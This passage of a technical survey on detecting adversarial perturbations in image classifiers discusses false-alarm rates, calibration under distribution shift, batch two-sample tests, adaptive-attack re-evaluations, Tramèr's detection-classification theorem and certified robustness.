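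Catching the last 5% of attacks would barely change the share of alarms that are real. To make half the alarms real, the defender would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%. Even with the 99.97% detection rate and 0.027% false-alarm rate that Wan and Yang measured, only about 27% of alarms would be real.

A detector's precision (the share of its alarms that are real) is often higher in tests than in use because half of the test images are attacked. A detector that catches 99 of 100 attacked images and flags 2 of 100 clean ones has a precision of 98% on such a test set. If only one input in 10,000 were attacked, its precision would be about 0.5%.

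### When clean inputs change

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, from May 2026, shows how well a threshold set on clean images works when the images change. Its detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a layer's activations with a few active features out of 32,768. It selects the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacked images compared with clean ones, then counts how many of them a new image activates. Choosing the features requires attacked images, but the threshold is set using 100 clean images and a target false-alarm rate of 2%.

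The tests used 100 clean and 100 attacked images from each of three datasets, two of everyday images and one of medical images. The table shows the version that combines three layers. The false alarm figures are calculated from the reported precision and detection rates.

| Images used to set up the detector | Test images | Clean images flagged, out of 100 | Attacked images detected |
|---|---|---|---|
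| Everyday | Same dataset | 0 to 2 | 99% to 100% |
| Medical | Same dataset | 2 to 5 | 91% to 92% |
| Everyday | Medical | 1 to 13 | 90% to 97% |
| Medical | Everyday | 2 to 22 | 99% to 100% |

With such a small calibration set, chance could easily produce five false alarms in 100, but not 22. The paper traces such failures to clean test images that activate more of the chosen features than the calibration images did. In another case the new images activated fewer features, so the threshold was too high and the detector missed attacks.

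Wan and Yang found a more extreme failure. They calibrated a detector called GeoLID on ImageNet photographs for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, but it flagged 57% of the clean images in EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. Recalibrating on 3,000 clean satellite images cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, but the detection rate fell from 84% to 29%. Much of the apparent detection had come from a threshold so low that most images exceeded it. Their own detector flagged none of the 2,000 clean satellite images with either threshold.

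Compression can cause the same problem without any change of subject. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tried to recognise attacked images from the instability they cause in deepfake detectors. Resaving images as JPEGs at quality settings from 50 to 80 produced instability patterns whose cosine similarity to those of attacks was above 0.92, where 1 means the same pattern up to scale. Genuine images with low JPEG quality almost always caused false alarms.

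A noisier camera could also cause false alarms, since random noise lowers the density PixelCNN assigns to an image much as an attack does. Some detectors seem less sensitive to noise. *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports 96.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99 for its detector under Gaussian noise, though this result doesn't cover JPEG compression. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) greatly reduced false alarms from noise and compression by adding noisy and compressed images to the training data and labelling them as clean. This works only if the defender anticipates each kind of harmless change.

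Another remedy is to reweight the calibration data, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes. If 10% of the calibration photographs show night scenes but 40% of new clean ones do, each night photograph should get a weight of 4 and each daytime one a weight of 2/3. The weighted ranks then reflect the new mixture. Reweighting cannot correct for night scenes if the calibration set has none.

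None of the studies described here tested a density detector in a deployed system, so their false-alarm rates come from research datasets, which change much less than real traffic.

### Checking a size estimate

The size estimator needs its own calibration, using test images with perturbations of known size. The defender groups these images into bins by predicted size and compares the average prediction in each bin with the average true size. If images with predictions near 4/255 have perturbations that average 2/255, the estimator overstates sizes in that range.

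In the single-feature example with attacks at 4/255 and 8/255, this check can expose a bad prior. The estimated mean perturbation size at an observed value of 3 was 5.2/255, assuming that each attack made up 5% of inputs. If each attack actually makes up only 0.05%, the true size averages about 0.3/255 among inputs with that value. The test set must therefore contain clean and attacked images in realistic proportions, or the defender must weight them to match.

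Gong and colleagues compare reconstructed and true lengths, which is close to this check, but they group images by true size. A defender sees only the predicted size and needs to know which true sizes produce that prediction.

An estimator can pass the check and still be useless. If a test set contains equal numbers of perturbations at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, an estimator that always answers 4.67/255 puts every input in one bin, and that bin's average is exactly right. Its root-mean-square error is still 2.5/255, so the defender should look at the error as well as the bins.

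If an estimator outputs an interval, the defender can count how often the interval contains the true size. Correct 90% intervals should contain it for between about 88% and 92% of 1,000 test images. A result of 84% would mean that the intervals are too narrow. The defender should also count separately for each size, because intervals that contain the true size every time at 2/255 and 4/255, but only 70% of the time at 8/255, still average 90% if the sizes are equally common.

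Conformal calibration can also set the width of these intervals. The defender computes the absolute error of the size estimate on 99 held-out perturbed images and uses the 90th smallest error as the margin on each side of a new estimate. The interval then contains the true size with at least 90% probability, provided that the new perturbed image is exchangeable with the held-out ones. This assumption is much stronger than the one behind a threshold set only on clean images, because the attacker chooses the perturbation. A new kind of attack voids the guarantee for the size estimate but not the false-alarm guarantee, which depends only on clean inputs.

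### Pooling inputs into a batch

A score too weak to identify one attacked input can still detect a group of them. Suppose attacked inputs score half a standard deviation higher than clean ones on average. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on one input detects 13% of attacks. The average score of 50 inputs has about one-seventh the standard deviation of a single score, so a test on that average detects a batch of 50 attacked inputs 97% of the time. If only ten of the 50 are attacked, the average shifts a fifth as much and the detection rate falls to 17%.

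Fisher's method pools the inputs' p-values by multiplying them. This is risky with conformal p-values because the method assumes independence, and they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%, and for one calibration set in ten it exceeds about 72%. They also give a corrected threshold. The problem is minor when the calibration set is much larger than the batch.

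A two-sample test compares the batch directly with a reference set of clean inputs. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a kernel k, which measures how similar two inputs are, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where x and x′ come from the reference distribution and y and y′ from the batch's. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and grows as inputs become more similar to their own group than to the other. To set the threshold, the defender can repeatedly shuffle the two groups together, split them at random and recompute the measure. If the batch is clean, the real split is just another random split, so it exceeds the 95th percentile at most about 5% of the time.

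In 2017, Grosse and colleagues tested batches of raw inputs with MMD and set the alarm threshold by resampling. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if all 200 repetitions of the test raised an alarm. For FGSM on handwritten digits at ε = 0.275, this took 50 attacked images. An attack that changed about 16 pixels took 100, and one that changed a single pixel was not confidently detected even with 500. The batches contained only attacked inputs, and the test could not identify which inputs in a mixed batch were adversarial.

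Their measurements also suggest that harmless changes could trigger the test. In their table, blurring the digits raised the MMD from 0.105 to 1.021, while FGSM raised it to 0.603. However, the accompanying text says that blurring significantly raised only the other distance they measured.

### When clean inputs dilute the batch

USAD, which Zhou and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces MMD with two measures based on the classifier's last hidden layer. The first, variance discrepancy, compares how spread out the features are. With a Gaussian kernel ℓ and features f(x), the spread is

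$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

and the measure is the squared difference between V for the reference set and V for the batch. The second adds random noise to each image several times, records how its features vary together, and compares these covariance matrices between the two groups. Attacked images often lie near a decision boundary, where features may react less steadily to noise. USAD combines the measures according to how much they vary and overlap on clean data.

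Zhou and colleagues tested batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 4/255, using a 5% significance level. They then replaced more and more of the attacked images with clean ones. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm. SAMMD is an earlier test that applies MMD to hidden features.

| Clean images in the batch | USAD | Variance discrepancy alone | SAMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 82.8% |
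| 20% | 100% | 100% | 62.0% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 34.4% |
| 60% | 90.0% | 99.8% | 19.6% |
| 80% | 35.0% | 77.8% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

The last row contains only false alarms, at a rate close to the intended 5%. Variance discrepancy alone did better than the combination in diluted batches, although the second measure helps when the attacker also targets the test. Adding MMD to USAD also made detection worse, lowering the rate at 1/255 from 77% to 61%.

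Larger batches make up for only some of the dilution. At 8/255 with 10% of images attacked, USAD's detection rate rose from 65% for batches of 50 to 96% for batches of 1,000. With 5% attacked, it rose from 15% to 40%, and with 2% attacked, it never exceeded 11%. When the attacked share halves, keeping the same detection rate takes roughly four times as much data. The size of the reference set also matters, because the precision of the comparison depends on nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference images and m is the batch size. With n fixed at 100, increasing m from 50 to 1,000 raises this figure only from 33 to 91.

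Batch tests are poorly suited to rare, isolated attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, 99.5% of batches of 50 contain none. Those 10,000 inputs make 200 batches, so testing at the 5% significance level produces about ten false alarms for a single attack. The tests are more useful when attacks arrive in bursts, for instance when someone sends many altered versions of an image to probe a classifier.

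Harmless shifts can also cause false alarms when testing batches. Zhou and colleagues tested CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Variance discrepancy flagged 9.8% of the clean batches and the noise-based measure flagged 7.8%, instead of 5%. When they raised the thresholds so that only 1% of these batches caused an alarm, both measures still detected more than 99% of PGD batches at 4/255. A batch from one user may differ from the reference set much more than CIFAR-10.1 does, for example if all 50 photographs show the same dog.

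An alarm for a batch doesn't identify the attacked inputs. Zhou and colleagues show how to split the measures into contributions from each input, so a defender can rank the inputs for checking, but their false-alarm guarantee applies only to the whole batch. A defender could instead run a single-input detector on flagged batches, where attacks should be much more common. If a fifth of the inputs in a flagged batch are attacked, about 96% of the alarms from a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate are correct. But if the batch alarm was false, all the single-input alarms in that batch are false too.

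## Evaluations against attackers who know the detector

Clean data are enough to set a detector's false-alarm rate, but not to measure how well it catches inputs designed to stay below its threshold. Most of the detection rates so far are for fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks usually lower them, often to almost nothing. When a detector seems to withstand an adaptive attack, the reader still has to work out whether the detector is strong or the attack was weak.

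### Why density scores leave room for an attacker

A density score measures how typical an input looks, not whether the classifier's answer is right. If an attack moves an image's hidden activations into the middle of the wrong class's cluster, they will look typical and the detector won't flag the image. The hidden layers stretch small perturbations, which makes them easier to detect but also lets an attacker move the activations a long way. A pixel change too small to turn one photograph into another can therefore bring its activations much closer to the other photograph's.

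Many attacked images look typical to a density model even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner ran a fixed attack on CIFAR-10 images and used Feinman and colleagues' kernel density estimate to score each image before and after the attack. The attacked image had the higher density 80% of the time, so no threshold that flags low densities can work on such data.

A second density, fitted to perturbed inputs, helps only if new attacks resemble old ones. Far from both sets of training data, the ratio of the two densities depends on the shape of the fitted curves rather than on evidence. In the earlier example of FGSM against a linear classifier, the attack reduced the overall variance from 5 to 3.25. If the defender fits a single Gaussian with mean 0 to each set, the log-likelihood ratio is

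$$\Lambda(x) = 0.215 - 0.054\,x^2$$

An input at x = 10 lies about 4.5 standard deviations from the clean mean, yet the clean density there is about 176 times the perturbed density. The detector would pass this input as clean because the old attack never produced anything like it.

The attacker also has a lot of freedom. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but a small change affects the alarm score only through its component along one direction, the one that raises the score fastest. Suppose that this direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that harms the classifier most. Among changes of a given L2 length that leave the alarm score unchanged, the most harmful one still has √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%, of the full effect. With a cosine of 0.9, it has 44%. Both figures assume that the classifier and the detector are roughly linear near the image. This may explain why a detector can flag nearly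 every fixed attack and still do little to limit an informed attacker.

### What re-evaluations found

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers in 2017. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a strong fixed attack. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the images that evaded each detector were visually indistinguishable from the originals.

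The kernel density estimate was one of the detectors that helped on MNIST, a simple dataset. Evading it raised the average L2 length of the perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the change. Keeping the detector secret did not help, because an attacker who built a substitute from 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded with perturbations of the same length.

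Feinman and colleagues' other feature, the uncertainty measured with dropout, resisted attack best. On CIFAR-10, evading it took a perturbation about five times as long, though at an L2 length of 1.1 the change was still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. They found that their objective was badly suited to the search and replaced it. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, although the first attack alone would have made the detector look fairly robust.

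Another detector looked for unusual variation along the directions in which clean images vary least. Its success on MNIST came from the dataset's blank borders and had little to do with attacks. In MNIST, those directions consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always 0 in clean digits and slightly above 0 after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank borders.

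Later tests, including Uesato and colleagues' 2018 attack on PixelCNN, mostly gave the same result. Tramèr (2021) reports in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that re-evaluations completely broke many published detectors. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* re-tested a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate. An adaptive PGD attack at ε = 0.03, about 8/255, fooled both the classifier and the detector on nearly every image.

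### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Each of these breaks used an attack designed for one detector. Tramèr instead proved a general link between detecting adversarial examples and classifying them correctly.

For the proof, Tramèr combines the classifier and the detector into one function that either labels an input or rejects it. The function is robust on a clean input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. A function that rejects everything is not robust, because it also rejects x.

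Tramèr's theorem turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly perturbed input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return the label of x′.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

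Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right by assumption. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may return a different input x′, but the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

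The detector is robust on x up to ε and accepts x′, so the label of x′ is also correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every input where the detector is robust at ε, and its accuracy on clean inputs is at least as high as the detector's.

In a one-dimensional example of the construction, clean inputs of class A are at 0 and clean inputs of class B are at 10. The detector labels anything within 1 of 0 as A and anything within 1 of 10 as B, and rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 8, because moving a clean input by 8 never reaches the other class's region. If the attacker moves an A to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within ε/2 = 4 of that point, from 0 to 8, where the only accepted inputs are labelled A, so it answers correctly. If the attacker moves the input to 5, the classifier searches from 1 to 9 and could find either label, but 5 is more than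 ε/2 from both clean inputs, so the construction doesn't guarantee a correct answer there.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can also correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message, because any two valid messages must be far enough apart.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the defender can build a detector that rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of it. Suppose this detector accepts x̂, which lies within ε of a clean input x on which the classifier is robust. The midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so it must share its label with both x̂ and x, which means x̂ and x have the same label. However, the detector also rejects clean inputs that lie within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy may be no higher than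 the classifier's accuracy under attack.

The classifier built from a detector is too slow to use, because it has to search every image within ε/2 of an input, which is intractable for a neural network. If robust classification were easy with unlimited computing time, we could learn little from the theorem about how hard detection is. Tramèr can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and there is growing evidence that robust classification is limited by data rather than computation. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images but makes errors on new ones.

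### Testing whether a claim is plausible

The theorem gives readers a way to check a published result without attacking the detector. Adding up every way to fail gives a lower bound on the accuracy that a paper implies under attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{clean error rate})$$

The reader then compares this figure, claimed for perturbations of size ε, with the accuracy of the best known robust classifier at ε/2. If the implied accuracy is much higher, the detector's designers have either made a breakthrough in robust classification or overestimated their detector.

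Tramèr applied the test to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than any then known. The table gives four examples, including the Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues and the detector Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021.

| Detector and dataset | Claimed at | Implied accuracy at half that size | Best classifier at half that size, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
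| Feinman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |

Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their results as claims about the worst case, which may be stronger than some designers intended. Raghuram and colleagues did use adaptive attacks, so their result better illustrates how weak such attacks can be. On MNIST, they reported missing at most 5% of attacks with an L2 length of up to 8.9, at a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. That length exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often submit a genuine picture of another digit, which no detector could tell from clean data.

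For certified models, whose stated accuracy is mathematically guaranteed, classification and detection are almost exactly as hard as the theorem predicts. One certified CIFAR-10 classifier had 39% accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both sizes were doubled, the accuracies were 33% and 32%.

A claim that passes the test may still be false, since attackers can break a detector even when the claims made for it are modest. The test needs a false-alarm rate and a miss rate at the same threshold, so it can't be used on a paper that reports only an AUROC. It also doesn't cover attacks whose size doesn't behave like a distance, such as visible patches measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover.

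### Training clean and perturbed inputs apart

*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* describes a network trained to remove the overlap between clean and adversarial activations, rather than a better density model. The network maps each image to a point in a space where each class has a Gaussian with a fixed centre, and adversarial examples have a separate centre at the origin.

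Each round of training starts with an adaptive attack on the current network. Attacked images that fool both the classifier and the detector go into the adversarial cluster, and the rest keep their original class. The network then learns to move every image towards its assigned centre. In use, the network picks the class centre nearest to the image and flags the image if it is too far from that centre.

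In the paper, an attack counts as successful if it fools the classifier and passes the detector on an image that both handled correctly before the attack. The table shows success rates for adaptive PGD on CIFAR-10, with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate. The adversarially trained classifier follows Mądry and colleagues, with low confidence as its alarm score.

| Largest perturbation | Separate clusters | Same network without an adversarial cluster | Adversarial training |
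|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 0.03 | 40% | 55% | 44% |
| L∞ 0.06 | 61% | 89% | 80% |
| L2 1.0 | 48% | 60% | 67% |
| L1 50 | 72% | 94% | 98% |

At the perturbation size used in training, 0.03, the method is only slightly better than adversarial training. Its advantage is larger for perturbation sizes and norms that neither network was trained on. In the worst case, the attacker still succeeds on 72% of images, or 51% on MNIST.

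The paper's attacks are more careful than most. Four of the seven are adapted to the detector and have full access to the network, while the other three use only outputs or training data. PGD runs for up to 1,000 steps, by which point more steps make little difference. The attacks without access to gradients did no better than those with it, and very large perturbations succeeded almost every time. If either result had been different, the network might have seemed robust only because its gradients were of little use to the attacks.

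The paper's summary gives a worst case of 51% because it includes only PGD. An adapted Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 2 succeeded on 57% of MNIST images, even with a looser threshold that allowed 2% false alarms. PGD succeeded on 5% with the same limit and threshold. The version without an adversarial cluster held the Carlini-Wagner attack to 17%, so separating the clusters weakened the defence on this test.

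The CIFAR-10 results raise no suspicion under Tramèr's test. The network classifies 84% of clean images correctly, so with 1% false alarms and 40% attack success at perturbations of size 0.03, it handles about half of all images safely. This implies a classifier with 50% accuracy at size 0.015 (about 4/255), which is below the 79% that the best classifier achieved in 2021.

### Three newer detectors

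MeetSafe, which fits a mixture model to three numbers computed from each image, was also tested against an attacker with full access. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations up to an L2 norm of 5, its accuracy over clean and attacked images was 0.745 with a 50-layer network and 0.896 with a 13-layer one. Zheng and Hong's detector, which fits a mixture model to hidden activations, scored 0.469 on the 50-layer network, slightly worse than guessing. If half the images were clean and 10% of those caused false alarms, Zheng and Hong's detector stopped about 4% of the attacks on that network and MeetSafe stopped 59%.

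Several signs suggest that the attack on MeetSafe was too weak. On the 13-layer network, MeetSafe scored 0.689 against a fixed Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.896 against the adaptive version. An attacker who knows the detector can still use the fixed attack, so the adaptive result should never be better for the defender. The designers also describe an all-or-nothing rule, under which a batch of images ends up either fully successful or clean, so one image that resisted the attack might have left the whole batch clean. The whitening feature alone scored 0.792 on the 50-layer network, more than MeetSafe as a whole, although Carlini and Wagner had in 2017 evaded the detector that the feature comes from.

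Tramèr's test supports the same conclusion. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector's false-alarm and miss rates add up to twice its error rate, or 21% for the 13-layer network. Subtracting that and the network's 12% error on clean images from 100% gives an implied accuracy of about 67% at an L2 length of 5. The figure for the 50-layer network is about 37%. By the theorem, a classifier without a detector could reach the same accuracies at a length of 2.5. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% accuracy at 2.0. Robust classifiers may have improved since then, but a mixture of three simple features is unlikely to have closed such a gap.

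*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches small extra networks to its layers. Using only clean images, each network learns to pull images of the same class together and push different classes apart, so that a perturbed image should stand out between the clusters. An existing detector then uses these refined features instead of the classifier's original ones.

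The best version of the detector had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 90.1% over three datasets, three kinds of network and several fixed attacks. Under an adaptive attack it scored 70.0%. If half the test images are attacked, a detector that flags every image scores 66.7%, because its precision is 50% and its detection rate is 100%. In four of the nine combinations of dataset and network, the new detector scored 66.4% to 66.6%. Only one combination, a transformer on CIFAR-10, scored well above 66.7%, at 80.6%.

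The detector may do worse against an adaptive attacker than it did in Mizrahi and colleagues' tests. They borrowed their attack from one designed for an older detector based on nearest neighbours, and an attack built for the new features could evade detection more often. They also chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 in each setting, which a defender can't do without labelled examples of the attack. Carlini and Wagner had recommended reporting the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, which would have shown more clearly how well the detector still worked under the adaptive attack.

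Mizrahi and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack on ShuffleDetect, an earlier detector that rearranges patches of an image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. In 17 of 18 settings, the detector's F1 under this attack stayed within two points of its F1 under the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. On ImageNet with a transformer, it was 98.6% under both. The adaptive attack apparently failed to target the detector, so the high score is not evidence of robustness.

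Attacks aimed at USAD, the batch test from Zhou and colleagues, weakened it, but larger batches restored its power, an option that single-input detectors lack. One would expect this if the attack shrinks each input's shift without removing it. Suppose an adaptive attack leaves inputs scoring, on average, only a fifth of a standard deviation above clean ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on the average score detects 41% of batches of 50 fully attacked inputs, but 97% of batches of 300. An attacker who reproduced the clean distribution exactly, as Franzmeyer and colleagues did with mirrored observations, would escape detection at any batch size.

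### Certificates from mixture structure

A certificate avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough, because it covers every attack up to a stated size. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use Gaussian mixtures to certify a classifier rather than to raise alarms. They fine-tune a pretrained image encoder so that its outputs roughly follow a mixture, and fit one Gaussian to each class. The class with the highest score wins:

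$$s_k(z) = -(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k) - \log\det\Sigma_k + 2\log\pi_k$$

Here z is the encoder's output. The score is twice the logarithm of the class's weighted density plus a constant, so this is Bayes' rule for the mixture.

Let m be the winner's lead over the runner-up. No change to z shorter than the following radius can alter the answer:

$$r = \frac{m}{c + \sqrt{c^2 + a\,m}}$$

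The constant c is half the fastest rate at which the lead can shrink at z, and the constant a allows for that rate increasing farther from z. If all classes have the same covariance, a is 0 and the radius is m/(2c). For example, two equally common classes in one dimension might have variance 1 and means of 0 and 4. At z = 1, their scores are −1 and −9, apart from shared terms, so m = 8, c = 4 and the radius is 1. The certificate is exact here because the boundary is at 2, a distance of 1 from z.

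The attacker changes the image rather than z, so the certificate also needs a limit on how much the encoder can stretch a change. If the encoder stretches changes near the image by at most a factor of 5, a radius of 1 in z becomes 0.2 in the image. This factor is the local Lipschitz constant. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate it with a method called CLEVER, which samples gradients around the image and extrapolates to the largest. The estimate can be too low, which would make the stated radius too large, so for a real network the result does not prove that no attack exists within that radius.

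The other assumption is that the encoder's outputs follow the fitted mixture. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the mixture is at most κ, certified accuracy is at most √(κ/2) lower under the true distribution than under the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 allows a drop of up to 10 percentage points, and one of 0.5 allows up to 50, so the bound is useful only when the mixture fits very closely.

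On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy on clean images was 90.1%. Its certified accuracy was 84.5% at an L2 perturbation size of 0.25 (the best earlier result in the comparison was 81.0%), 78.2% at 0.5 (earlier best 60.2%) and 40.5% at 1.0 (earlier best 39.5%). The 18-point gain at 0.5 is impressive if the Lipschitz estimates are correct. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at 1.0 was 45.7%, compared with 67.0% for a method that uses diffusion models, but the new method took under 3 minutes per image and the diffusion method took 36.

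Tramèr's converse turns this classifier into a detector by rejecting any image whose certified radius is too small. Requiring a radius of 1.0 would make the detector robust to changes with an L2 size of up to 2.0. This covers every 8/255 change to a CIFAR-10 image, since those changes have an L2 size of at most 1.74, but the detector would reject or mislabel about 60% of clean images. Requiring a radius of only 0.5 would raise accuracy on clean images to 78.2%, but would guarantee robustness only up to an L2 size of 1.0.

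### Attacks on the size estimate

An attacker may also want the defender to underestimate the size of a perturbation. A purifier that sets its noise level from that estimate would then add too little noise to remove the perturbation, and a system that sends only strongly perturbed inputs to a human inspector would accept the input without inspection.

The experiments on size estimation described earlier don't include an attack built to lower the estimate. The PGD attacks on SSNI targeted the purifier as well as the classifier, so they might have benefited from a low noise level, but the reported accuracies don't show whether they did. Lin and colleagues came closer to such an attack with their smooth patterns, which barely raised SSNI's noise level.

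A size estimate is probably no harder to fool than an alarm. Collaert and colleagues' flow model uses the same number for both, so any input that stays below the alarm threshold also has a small estimated size. The mixture approach has the same weakness. In the single-feature example, if an attacker changes the image by 8/255 but keeps the feature at 1, the estimated size is 0.2/255. Even if the defender knows that an attack took place, the estimate is 4.1/255, about half the true size.

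Tramèr's theorem also limits what a size estimator can achieve. Suppose that no perturbation smaller than 0.2 fools the classifier, and that an estimator is accurate to within 0.1 for perturbations up to some size ε, whatever the attacker does. Rejecting every input with an estimate of 0.1 or more would then catch every adversarial example up to ε and accept every clean input. By the theorem, this detector would yield a classifier that is robust at ε/2. An estimator this accurate against informed attackers would be at least as great an advance as a robust detector.
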